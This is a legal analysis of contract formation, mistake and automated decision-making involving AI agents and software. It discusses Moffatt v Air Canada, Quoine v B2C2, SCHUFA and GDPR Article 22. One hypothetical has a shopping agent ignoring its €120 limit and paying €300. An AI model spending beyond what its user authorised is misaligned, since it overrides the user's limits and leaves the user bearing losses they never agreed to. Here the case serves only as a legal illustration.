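These rules rest on the theory that an automated system is a tool. UNCITRAL takes this view, and the American drafters reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. The "electronic agent" in UETA is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential statement of American common law from 2006, a computer program is likewise an instrument of its user and can be neither a principal nor an agent.

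The drafters' argument that a machine has no will explains why the machine cannot be the buyer, but not why the buyer is the user rather than the programmer or the provider. A better reason for choosing the user, given by the British law firm Cripps in *Artificial acceptance*, is that merchants cannot know whether a customer is using an AI system, so they should not carry the risk of its choices. Users can at least decide whether to delegate a purchase and how much to let the system spend.

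That reason may weaken as shopping agents begin to identify themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols through which a merchant can learn what an agent is authorised to buy. A merchant who receives that information and sells something else can hardly claim not to have known the agent's limits. An older objection is that a tool does not normally choose the seller or the terms. Kis (2004) argued in *Contracts and Electronic Agents* that existing legal principles did not provide an appropriate framework for contracts made by electronic agents.

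A second theory applies the law of agency to the system itself. Samir Chopra and Laurence White defended this approach in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, and can bind the principal within limits. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority is what the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent may do.

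The difference matters if the shopping agent ignores the €120 limit and pays €300. Under the tool theory, the order is still the shopper's, though she may have a defence such as mistake. Under the agency theory, the agent had no actual authority to spend €300, so the shop must show apparent authority, perhaps by pointing to the access she gave it to her account and payment card. The law firm Pinsent Masons takes a similar view. It advises retailers to consider how they verify an AI agent's authority, and warns that authority may be hard to prove afterwards if one agent delegates to another.

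Agency law gives the user more protection and fits the ordinary way of talking about delegation, but it has a serious gap. In American law, agency is a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act and owes the principal duties of loyalty. A program can legally do neither. A human agent who exceeds her authority may also have to compensate the outsider who trusted her. A program has no money, so if the shopper is not bound by the contract, the shop has to find someone else to claim against or bear the loss.

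Parts of agency law may still be useful even if the law does not treat programs as agents in the full sense. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI systems to agents that act for people but have no intentions. They argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind these systems to objective standards of conduct. Their argument mainly concerns liability for harm and does not establish who the buyer is under a contract.

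The third theory would make the system a legal person, able to own property and be a party in its own right. Companies already have this status, although a company has no mind apart from the people who run it. Chopra and White considered personhood possible in principle. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, chiefly so that they could be held responsible for damage they caused.

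For contracts, the proposal solves little at present. A supplier would want to know what assets the system had. If it had none, the manufacturer could place risky orders in the system's name and keep the profitable ones for itself. Legislators could require capital or insurance, as they sometimes do for companies, but someone would have to supply the money, and it would be simpler to make that person the party. The tool theory seems the best default for contracts today, mainly because it gives the other side an identifiable party. It is still reasonable to consider the limits of a delegation, as the agency theory does, and the law of mistake or an agreed term can take account of them.

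### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered an argument close to the personhood theory. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

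In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

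The case is evidence that a business cannot disown its chatbot's statements, but it was not about forming a contract. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and resulting loss. The tribunal awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, without finding that the chatbot had agreed to a refund on the airline's behalf. It also did not have to choose between holding the chatbot's user or its provider responsible, because Air Canada was the only respondent.

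### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A more recent dispute concerns a shopping agent. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose "Assistant" can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued under federal and Californian statutes against unauthorised computer access, complaining among other things that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalled calling that decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the federal statute to such technology.

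The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not. The federal statute refers to "whoever" obtains access, which the court read to mean a person, not a software tool. The Assistant's design mattered to the result because it sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon. The court left open the possibility of a different result for an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection to the website.

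This applies the tool theory in another area of law, and it attributes the act to the same person as Article 7 would. But the two tests could identify different people. If the Assistant ran entirely on Perplexity's servers, Perplexity might be the one accessing Amazon, while the customer who asked for the goods would still be the obvious buyer. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to succeed under the computer-access statutes, and left contract claims open. FindLaw reported that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

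Even when the customer is clearly the buyer, some questions about her contract remain. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks whether the acceptance is her earlier configuration of the agent or the agent's later click. The answer matters for terms that appear only at checkout, such as an arbitration clause. If she accepted by configuring the agent, she did so before anyone had shown her those terms. If the click was the acceptance, the terms were on the screen, but only the agent was there to process them.

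### Settling attribution by contract

Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance whose act an automated order will be. The European Law Institute (ELI) is drafting terms for this purpose with UNCITRAL. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (version of 28 May 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not approved. The terms are for contracts between businesses and could go into a framework agreement or a platform's contract with its users.

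Under the basic term, a party bears the legal effects of an action by its system if the party would otherwise have taken that action itself. This helps when a buyer and seller share one platform system. The order is the buyer's because the buyer would otherwise have placed it, and the confirmation is the seller's because the seller would otherwise have sent it. The term binds only those who agreed to it.

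The parties then choose what happens when the system does something unexpected. Under option A, the user is not bound by an outcome that meets the contract's definition of "unexpected". Option B lets the user object promptly to an action it could not reasonably have expected. The two sides then review the action and may agree to release the user. Option C requires prompt notice from the user whether it wants to reject an unexpected outcome or keep it. Option D requires notice only for rejection, so a user that stays silent remains bound.

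Option D seems the most workable. Under option A, a supplier could ship goods on an order that had no effect, and no one would have to warn it. Option B gives the user little if the other side can refuse to release the user, and option C leaves unclear what happens if the user gives neither notice. All four options also combine questions that Article 7 keeps separate. Under the Model Law, an unexpected order is still the user's act, and other rules determine its consequences. In these options, the attribution clause can also relieve the user of the order's legal effects.

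The draft also covers a party that uses a system the contract does not permit. The parties may leave such actions outside their agreed terms, treat the use as a breach, or hold the user to the results and make it compensate the other side for any loss. If they choose the last option, they may also remove the user's right to object to unexpected outcomes. A supplier that has approved one purchasing program, for example, would then not bear the risk of the buyer replacing it without telling the supplier.

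Consumers rarely negotiate terms like these. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers of shopping agents instead use disclaimers, spending limits, requests for confirmation and logs of the agent's actions. A disclaimer in the model company's terms may limit what the shopper can recover from the company, though a court might refuse to enforce one that puts the whole risk on her. The disclaimer does not by itself settle her rights and obligations towards the shop, which was not a party to those terms. The shop needs a term of its own for that, or a platform rule that she has accepted.

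## Intention, knowledge and mistake when no human decided

The rules on attribution treat the order in case 1 as the manufacturer's, but they do not settle whether the manufacturer can escape the contract. That often depends on what somebody intended or knew. A buyer may escape a contract if the seller knew that the buyer had misread the price, and a false statement is usually fraudulent only if the person making it knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. When two programs make a contract, there may be nobody whose thoughts a judge could examine. The leading judgment on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by four judges to one.

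### The objective test

Judges can usually decide whether two parties agreed without knowing what either was thinking. Under the objective test, an offer means what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood by it. If a sales manager offers valves at €90 when he meant to write €95, and the buyer has no reason to suspect a slip, an acceptance makes a contract at €90. A purchasing program fits the test just as well. The supplier receives an ordinary-looking acceptance for 500 valves and can reasonably understand that the manufacturer wants 500 valves, whatever its staff were doing at the time. (Official decisions may be different: in *Pintarich*, an Australian court required an actual mental process.)

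The test has an exception for cases where one party knows that the other is mistaken about a term of the contract. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer refused a delivery of oats because he had wanted old oats and these were new. As the Singapore Court of Appeal read the case, a buyer who is merely wrong about the age of the oats has to take them, even if the seller notices the error and keeps quiet. He can refuse them only if the seller knows he believes the contract promises old oats. Both requirements, a mistake about a term and the other party's knowledge of it, are hard to apply to programs.

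### Thirteen trades on a thin market

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program placed orders based on prices from other exchanges.

B2C2, an English company, also made markets there, using deterministic software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software calculated prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange and placed its own orders. Boonen realised that the exchange might one day have too few orders for this calculation, so he wrote in a fallback "deep price" of 10 Bitcoin for 1 Ethereum to keep the software running. When the fallback eventually took effect, the market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

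On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several of its systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new Ethereum orders. No error message appeared because the relevant alert was off. The existing orders gradually dwindled. On 19 April Quoine's platform calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum might be unable to repay it. The platform automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

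In thirteen trades the two customers bought about 309 Ethereum for about 3,093 Bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. At the market rate, they would have paid about 12 Bitcoin. One of them, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 Bitcoin, and the platform had no check to stop it from spending more.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made a filled order irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made the trades by mistake, so the contracts were void or at least voidable.

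### What the programmer knew

B2C2 won at trial, and the majority dismissed Quoine's appeal on the contract claim. None of the judges doubted that programs could make contracts. The majority drew on a 2007 English decision that insurance policies issued automatically by software bound the insurer even while it was unaware of them.

Singapore law gives a mistaken party two ways out of a contract. At common law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, the contract is voidable if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably. English courts probably do not recognise the second way.

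The majority found no mistake about a term. Both programs had run exactly as written, and the customers' error was to assume that the platform would work properly. This reasoning could be harsh on users of automated systems. If a firm's purchasing system works as designed but places an absurd order, the firm's mistake is about how its system would behave, so at common law the order might stand even if the supplier knew that something was wrong. The judges left open whether equity could help with such a mistake.

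The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case that mattered. Nobody there was aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, commenting on the trial judgment, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake nobody has made yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only have the type of mistake in mind. They also counted anything that he or the person running the program learned before the contract was made. A firm that discovers a fault on the other side and leaves its program running to profit from it therefore cannot rely on its earlier innocence.

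Boonen had known that trades at the fallback price were possible but thought them unlikely. The trial judge accepted that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and Boonen had lowered it twice, to 50 Bitcoin and then to 10. The email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards. B2C2 therefore kept its contractual claim. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the Bitcoin, because its price had risen so much since the trades, and left damages for a later hearing.

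### Lord Mance's dissent

Quoine had proposed a different test, under which a judge would imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor that night. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results.

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, thought the majority's test was artificial. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades in equity. He described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", and his test was what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what had happened and the state of the market. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had broken, as Boonen did. He argued that the majority's approach requires either predicting the future or proving that every possible trade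 at the fallback price would be a mistake. It also leaves out the market conditions at the time of the trade, which are normally central to deciding whether someone knew of an error.

Quoine's carelessness makes the majority's result easier to accept. Lord Mance replied that mistaken parties are often somewhat at fault, and that the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He seems right on this point, and the majority's test also has the weakness of favouring a programmer who gives little thought to extreme cases. But the case for certainty is stronger than he allowed. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that those sales should prevent cancellation, but similar sales in another case could make it very difficult to put everyone back where they started.

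### Models that learned their behaviour

Both judgments concern deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

The majority could apply its test because Boonen had chosen a particular number and could explain why. A language model that negotiates has no line of code in which someone chose such a number. Its behaviour comes from training on data, and the engineers who trained it probably never thought about valves, let alone this supplier's price for them. A judge who examined the engineers' knowledge would find almost nothing relevant, so a firm that used the model would hardly ever "know" of the other side's mistake.

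The inquiry in *Quoine* was possible because a person had chosen the response. Determinism is also not quite the right dividing line, because engineers can set some trained models to give the same output whenever they receive the same input, even though nobody chose those outputs in advance.

Part of the majority's test could still work for a learned model, because it includes the knowledge of the person running the program. That person is the deployer, and the evidence of what it knew would be the instructions it gave, the limits it set and the logs its staff read. If a firm tells its agent to find sellers' pricing errors and buy before the sellers notice, the firm's purpose is clear even though nobody programmed any particular purchase. The case is harder if the firm only told the agent to buy cheaply and the agent then accepted an obviously mistaken price. No person knew of the mistake,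 so on the majority's approach the seller would probably lose. Lord Mance's test is better suited to this case because it does not depend on how the program works. But it only covers errors that a trader would recognise at once, and a model that concedes an unusually long warranty may not have made so obvious an error.

### The state-of-mind rule that UNCITRAL dropped

While drafting the 2024 Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule to help judges decide what a party intended or knew when its system acted. One suggestion was to infer the party's state of mind from the system's design, including its programming, and from the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. Considering those circumstances would have been useful for learned models, since they concern the deployer's own conduct.

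UNCITRAL left the rule out because national laws set so many different requirements about intention and knowledge, in so many situations. This is a fair point, since the knowledge that makes a statement fraudulent is different from the knowledge that prevents a seller from relying on a buyer's mistake, and one list of factors might suit neither. But without the rule, judges in each country have to work out the answer themselves, and they may well disagree, as the judges in Singapore did.

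### Typing errors and system errors

Legislators have mostly dealt with narrower problems. Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers changes and errors in messages between the parties. For example, a buyer's system might turn an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000 after the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. The buyer can avoid the effect of the altered order if the buyer followed the procedure and the seller did not, and the seller would have caught the error by following it.

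Another rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with a machine, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. She can avoid the effect of the order if the machine gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received (or destroy it if the seller says so), and not have benefited from it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reasoned that people dealing with each other have a better chance of correcting an error before anyone acts on it, whereas a machine may already have sent the goods. A seller can escape the rule by adding a confirmation screen, but not by adding a contract term.

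Article 14 of the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention similarly lets a person who makes an input error, or the firm she acts for, withdraw the part of the message that contains the error if the other side's system offers no way to correct it. This applies only if she gives notice as soon as possible and neither she nor the firm has received any material benefit from the goods or services.

These rules cover human slips, so they do not help when a program makes the error. If a shopper's AI agent orders ten pairs of shoes instead of one, no person has mistyped anything. UETA's drafters called this a system error and left it to the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on an applicable procedure for detecting errors. A shopper who types her own order may therefore have more protection than one who leaves it to an agent.

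Virginia has a broader rule for computer information transactions, which include software licences. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract, but a court may grant appropriate relief if their operations resulted from fraud, "electronic mistake, or the like". A judge with such a power could reach Lord Mance's result without investigating what any programmer knew. However, the section does not define an electronic mistake, and B2C2 could have argued that there is none when a program works exactly as written.

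### A price at a hundredth of the usual level

Under Article 7(3) of the 2024 Model Law, an unexpected action is still attributed to the user. A firm that wants to avoid the consequences must rely on other rules, such as the law of mistake or, in a State that adopts it, Article 8. UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because a special rule on unexpected actions might interfere with national contract law, though some States might find it a useful supplement.

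Article 8 starts from the principle that a firm bears the risk of its system's output. The other party may not rely on an action, however, if both of these conditions are true:

1. The firm could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or ought to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

Suppose a wholesaler normally sells a pump for €2,000. One night its pricing system lists the pump at €20. A dealer orders fifty and the system confirms the sale, so the dealer owes €1,000 for pumps that normally cost €100,000.

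The listing by itself probably does not bind the wholesaler. According to UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006), a proposal on a website open to everyone is normally only an invitation to make offers, since a seller with limited stock might otherwise have to fill an unlimited number of orders. The dealer's order is the offer, and the wholesaler's confirmation is the acceptance. But this gives the wholesaler little protection if its system confirms every order within a second.

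The first condition is objective and depends on the circumstances when the system acted, including the type of transaction and the practices of the trade. If nobody in the trade sells new pumps at 99 per cent off, the wholesaler could not reasonably have expected the sale. Its case would be much weaker if the system had made the same error a week earlier and the wholesaler had left it running.

The second condition concerns the dealer. If he bought the same pump for €1,900 last month, he can hardly believe that a price of €20 is genuine. If the price were €1,400, he might reasonably think the wholesaler was clearing old stock, and he could then rely on the confirmation even if the wholesaler's managers were astonished. If it were €1,900, the wholesaler would probably fail on the first condition as well.

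When both conditions are met, the dealer cannot insist on delivery at €20. Article 8 takes away the dealer's right to rely on the confirmation, and so to claim that there was a contract at that price, but it does not make the contract void or voidable. It applies whether the system malfunctioned or worked as designed, so the wholesaler does not have to show a mistake about a term, which was Quoine's difficulty at common law. Article 8 does not settle who has to prove the conditions, and it leaves the ordinary law of mistake available.

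If the dealer's order also came from a program, perhaps nobody saw the price until morning. UNCITRAL explains the second condition in terms of what a reasonable person in the same situation ought to have known, but it does not say whether that person is assumed to know what information the program received. If so, the result is close to Lord Mance's test. If not, a dealer who automated his purchases could keep a bargain that a competitor who read the listing would lose. The first reading seems better, because automation alone should not improve a party's legal position.

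### Who bears the risk

Even under Article 8, Quoine might still have lost. Its customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 arguably ought to have known that. But the parties' agreement, which can include a platform's rules, overrides the article, and Quoine's rules made filled orders irreversible. Quoine had also posted a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the statement was not part of the user agreement because Quoine had not alerted users to any new term. An exchange that wants the power to cancel such trades has to include it in its terms and notify users.

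In case 1, the manufacturer initially bears the risk of a surprising order because it can limit what its system spends and the supplier cannot. As early as its work on the 1996 Model Law, UNCITRAL rejected the idea that a firm could limit its liability for a faulty program, as agency law sometimes allows for a faulty human agent.

Suppose the system orders 5,000 valves when the factory needs 500. If the supplier knows little about the factory, it can rely on the order, and the manufacturer has to pay for all 5,000 or negotiate. If the supplier has delivered 500 a month for years and knows that the factory cannot use more, it ought to call before making more than 500. In a State that has enacted Article 8, a supplier with that knowledge may be unable to rely on the order. Elsewhere the manufacturer depends on the ordinary law of mistake, and under the majority's reasoning in *Quoine* it could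 lose even if the supplier suspected that the order was a mistake.

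## Decisions based solely on automated processing

Contract law mostly lets a firm make decisions without human involvement and holds the firm to the results. Limits on this practice come largely from data-protection law, above all Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied in the European Union since May 2018. Only natural persons can rely on Article 22, so it protects the loan applicant in case 2 but not the two companies in case 1. A French statute of 1978 had already barred administrative and private decisions that assessed a person's behaviour from resting solely on an automated profile, and it was stricter still for court decisions. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive then required all member states to adopt a similar rule.

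### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The rule applies only if all three elements are present: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone's reliability, health or other characteristics, is often a step towards a decision, but producing a profile that nobody uses is not itself a decision.

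A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling her contract or denying her a state benefit. The phrase "similarly significant" is vaguer. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection regulators applied it to decisions that affect a person's access to credit, health care, a job or a university place. They thought most targeted advertising did not qualify, but made an exception for cases such as repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone already in financial trouble.

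The third element, "solely", has caused the most litigation. If any human contribution were enough to avoid Article 22, a firm could avoid it by employing one person to approve every output without reviewing it.

Even when all three elements are present, the firm may automate the decision in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller. (The controller is whoever determines why and how to process the data, which usually means the deployer.)
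2. EU or national law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Consent can be hard for firms to rely on because it must be freely given. A bank that offers no other way to apply for a loan, for example, will struggle to show that its applicants had a choice. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, are subject to tighter limits, and a contract is not enough to justify them.

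A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 requires a human to take part before the decision unless an exception applies, in which case it is enough that someone is available to review it afterwards on request.

### A prohibition or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about what a firm had to do if nobody complained. The text speaks of a "right" and appears in the chapter on the rights of individuals, next to the right to object to some uses of one's data. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that both rights applied only when a person exercised them, so a bank could automate its refusals until an applicant objected. The parallel directive on policing supports this reading, because there EU legislators expressly told member states to prohibit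 such decisions.

The regulators read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. The exceptions support this reading, since it would be odd to require explicit consent to a practice that was lawful until somebody objected. The reading also makes practical sense, because people often don't know that a decision about them was automated and so wouldn't know to object.

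In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the regulators that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. A bank must therefore qualify for an exception before it uses the system.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the resulting scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The regulator in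 Hesse declined to act, and OQ sued.

Under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would owe no explanation of the score because only the lender makes a decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it does not know how the agency calculated it. The Court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. Calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

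Under the contract law rules on attribution, the refusal is the bank's act, whoever calculated the score. Under Article 22, however, the agency can be responsible for a decision of its own, although it never dealt with the applicant. These results are compatible because the rules serve different purposes. A supplier or customer needs to know who the other party is, while a person who wants to understand a score needs access to whoever produced it.

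The Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that rejects everyone below a fixed score clearly does. A bank probably does not if its loan officers weigh the score as one of ten factors and regularly lend to applicants with poor scores. Many lenders fall between these two cases, and a credit agency may not know how each of its customers uses the scores. The Court also left the German court to decide whether a national provision on scoring could count as an authorising law, though it indicated serious doubts that the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

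### What the person can find out

People find it hard to contest a decision when they don't know the reasons for it. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The Court interpreted this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving details. The Court held that the company had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would suffice. Showing how far different data would have changed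 the outcome might be enough. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill can check whether the bill was hers.

An agency that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest against the person's. This works fairly well for a scorecard with twenty inputs. With a large model, an account of which input changes would have altered the result may be accurate but reveal little about why the model behaves that way. The person may therefore be able to correct her data but not to show that the model's reasoning is unsound.

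### When human involvement is meaningful

Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, a firm cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies a machine's output without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has similarly said of AI that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation along with other factors, and that their involvement must be more than a token gesture.

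Dutch courts applied these ideas in cases brought by drivers, most of them British, against the ride platforms Uber and Ola. The drivers sued in Amsterdam because the companies had their relevant offices there. In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialist team investigated the flags and two employees had to agree before an account was permanently closed. The court concluded that the decisions were not solely automated.

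The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that the human contribution was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its staff did in these drivers' cases or how well qualified they were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. Both courts examined much the same procedure, but the appeal judges wanted evidence that staff had reviewed each individual case, and they expected Uber to supply it. That seems right, since only the company has the records.

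In the Ola case, the company's system automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid. No employee took part, and the deductions affected the drivers' contractual rights, so the District Court applied Article 22 and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and the role they played. In the 2023 appeals, the higher court also applied Article 22 to automated systems that allocated rides and set fares. Each of these decisions is small, but together they determine what a driver earns.

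Together, the guidance and these rulings provide a working test. The reviewer needs authority, competence, information and time, and she has to use all of these before the decision takes effect. A loan officer who handles ninety files an hour and sees only a red or green light for each may have full formal authority, but she has forty seconds per file and nothing to read in it. A colleague who sees the application, the score and the reasons for it, and who can telephone the applicant, is much better able to review the decision.

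How often reviewers overrule the machine is useful but inconclusive evidence. If officers changed two results in ten thousand, they may have been rubber-stamping, or the model may have been good. It would help to know whether they opened the files, how long they spent on them, and how officers who disagreed were treated. The test also doesn't show whether a diligent reviewer would notice a mistake. Experiments are needed to find that out.

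*SCHUFA* implies that a human at the end of a chain of automated steps does not necessarily take the earlier steps outside Article 22. Suppose the bank's loan officer conducts a proper review but nearly always follows the agency's score. Her involvement may mean that the bank's refusal is not solely automated, but the score could still be an automated decision by the agency because the bank draws strongly on it.

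### What a breach does to the decision

Article 22 does not make decisions that breach it void. The GDPR works mainly through regulators and compensation. A regulator can order a firm to stop the processing and fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A person can sue for compensation, but a 2023 judgment about the Austrian postal service made clear that she must show some damage as well as a breach.

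National law determines whether the decision remains valid. The German default rule that prohibited acts are void may apply, since Article 22 is certainly a prohibition after *SCHUFA*. But the article's purpose often favours keeping the act in force. If a bank's app unlawfully approves a loan without human involvement, treating the contract as void could force the borrower to repay at once, which would harm the person the rule protects. The bank should also not be able to use its own breach to escape an unprofitable loan.

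Annulling an automated loan refusal would achieve little, since the applicant would still have no loan. Annulment matters most when an automated decision ends an existing relationship. In February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to restore the accounts of six drivers it had dismissed by algorithm. But Uber had not appeared to defend the case, so nobody disputed that reinstatement was the right remedy. The judgment is therefore weak authority for the view that a breach of Article 22 invalidates the decision.

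### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its new rules on automated decisions came into force on 5 February 2026.

Under the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions for most significant decisions. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests. It may not rely on the Act's new list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which a firm can use without weighing its own interests against the individual's. As safeguards, the firm must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that rely on sensitive data remain subject to the old kind of restriction. For these, the firm needs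 either explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement is or is not meaningful, which could provide certainty but would also allow a government to declare a fairly superficial review sufficient. The regulator undertook to rewrite its guidance on automated decisions for the new Act, and the government promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

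In practice, an EU lender must justify leaving people out of the decision before it refuses anyone, whereas a UK lender may refuse first, provided that an applicant who complains can reach a person. The British rule is simpler and avoids much argument about exceptions, but it depends heavily on people knowing and using their rights. A lender that receives few requests for review has little reason to check whether its refusals are correct.

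### Can automation be "necessary" if a human could decide?

The EU is reconsidering its rule, and the dispute centres on the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract. Almost any bank could pay people to read applications, so on a strict reading automation is hardly ever necessary.

The regulators' guidelines lean towards that view. Under them, an automated decision is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal effectively. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may be unable to find suitable candidates without first filtering them automatically. The Court of Justice has interpreted similar words elsewhere in the GDPR strictly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable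 and there is no workable, less intrusive alternative.

On a literal reading, the contract exception in Article 22 requires the *decision* to be necessary, not its automation. A bank must decide whether to lend before it lends, so it doesn't matter that a person could have made the same decision. But every contract requires somebody to decide to enter into it, so the exception would cover most decisions by private firms and leave little of the prohibition. A middle position seems preferable, under which automation must provide something the contract requires, such as an answer within seconds when a customer is paying at a checkout. Automating a mortgage decision would not meet this test if the applicant expects to wait two weeks.

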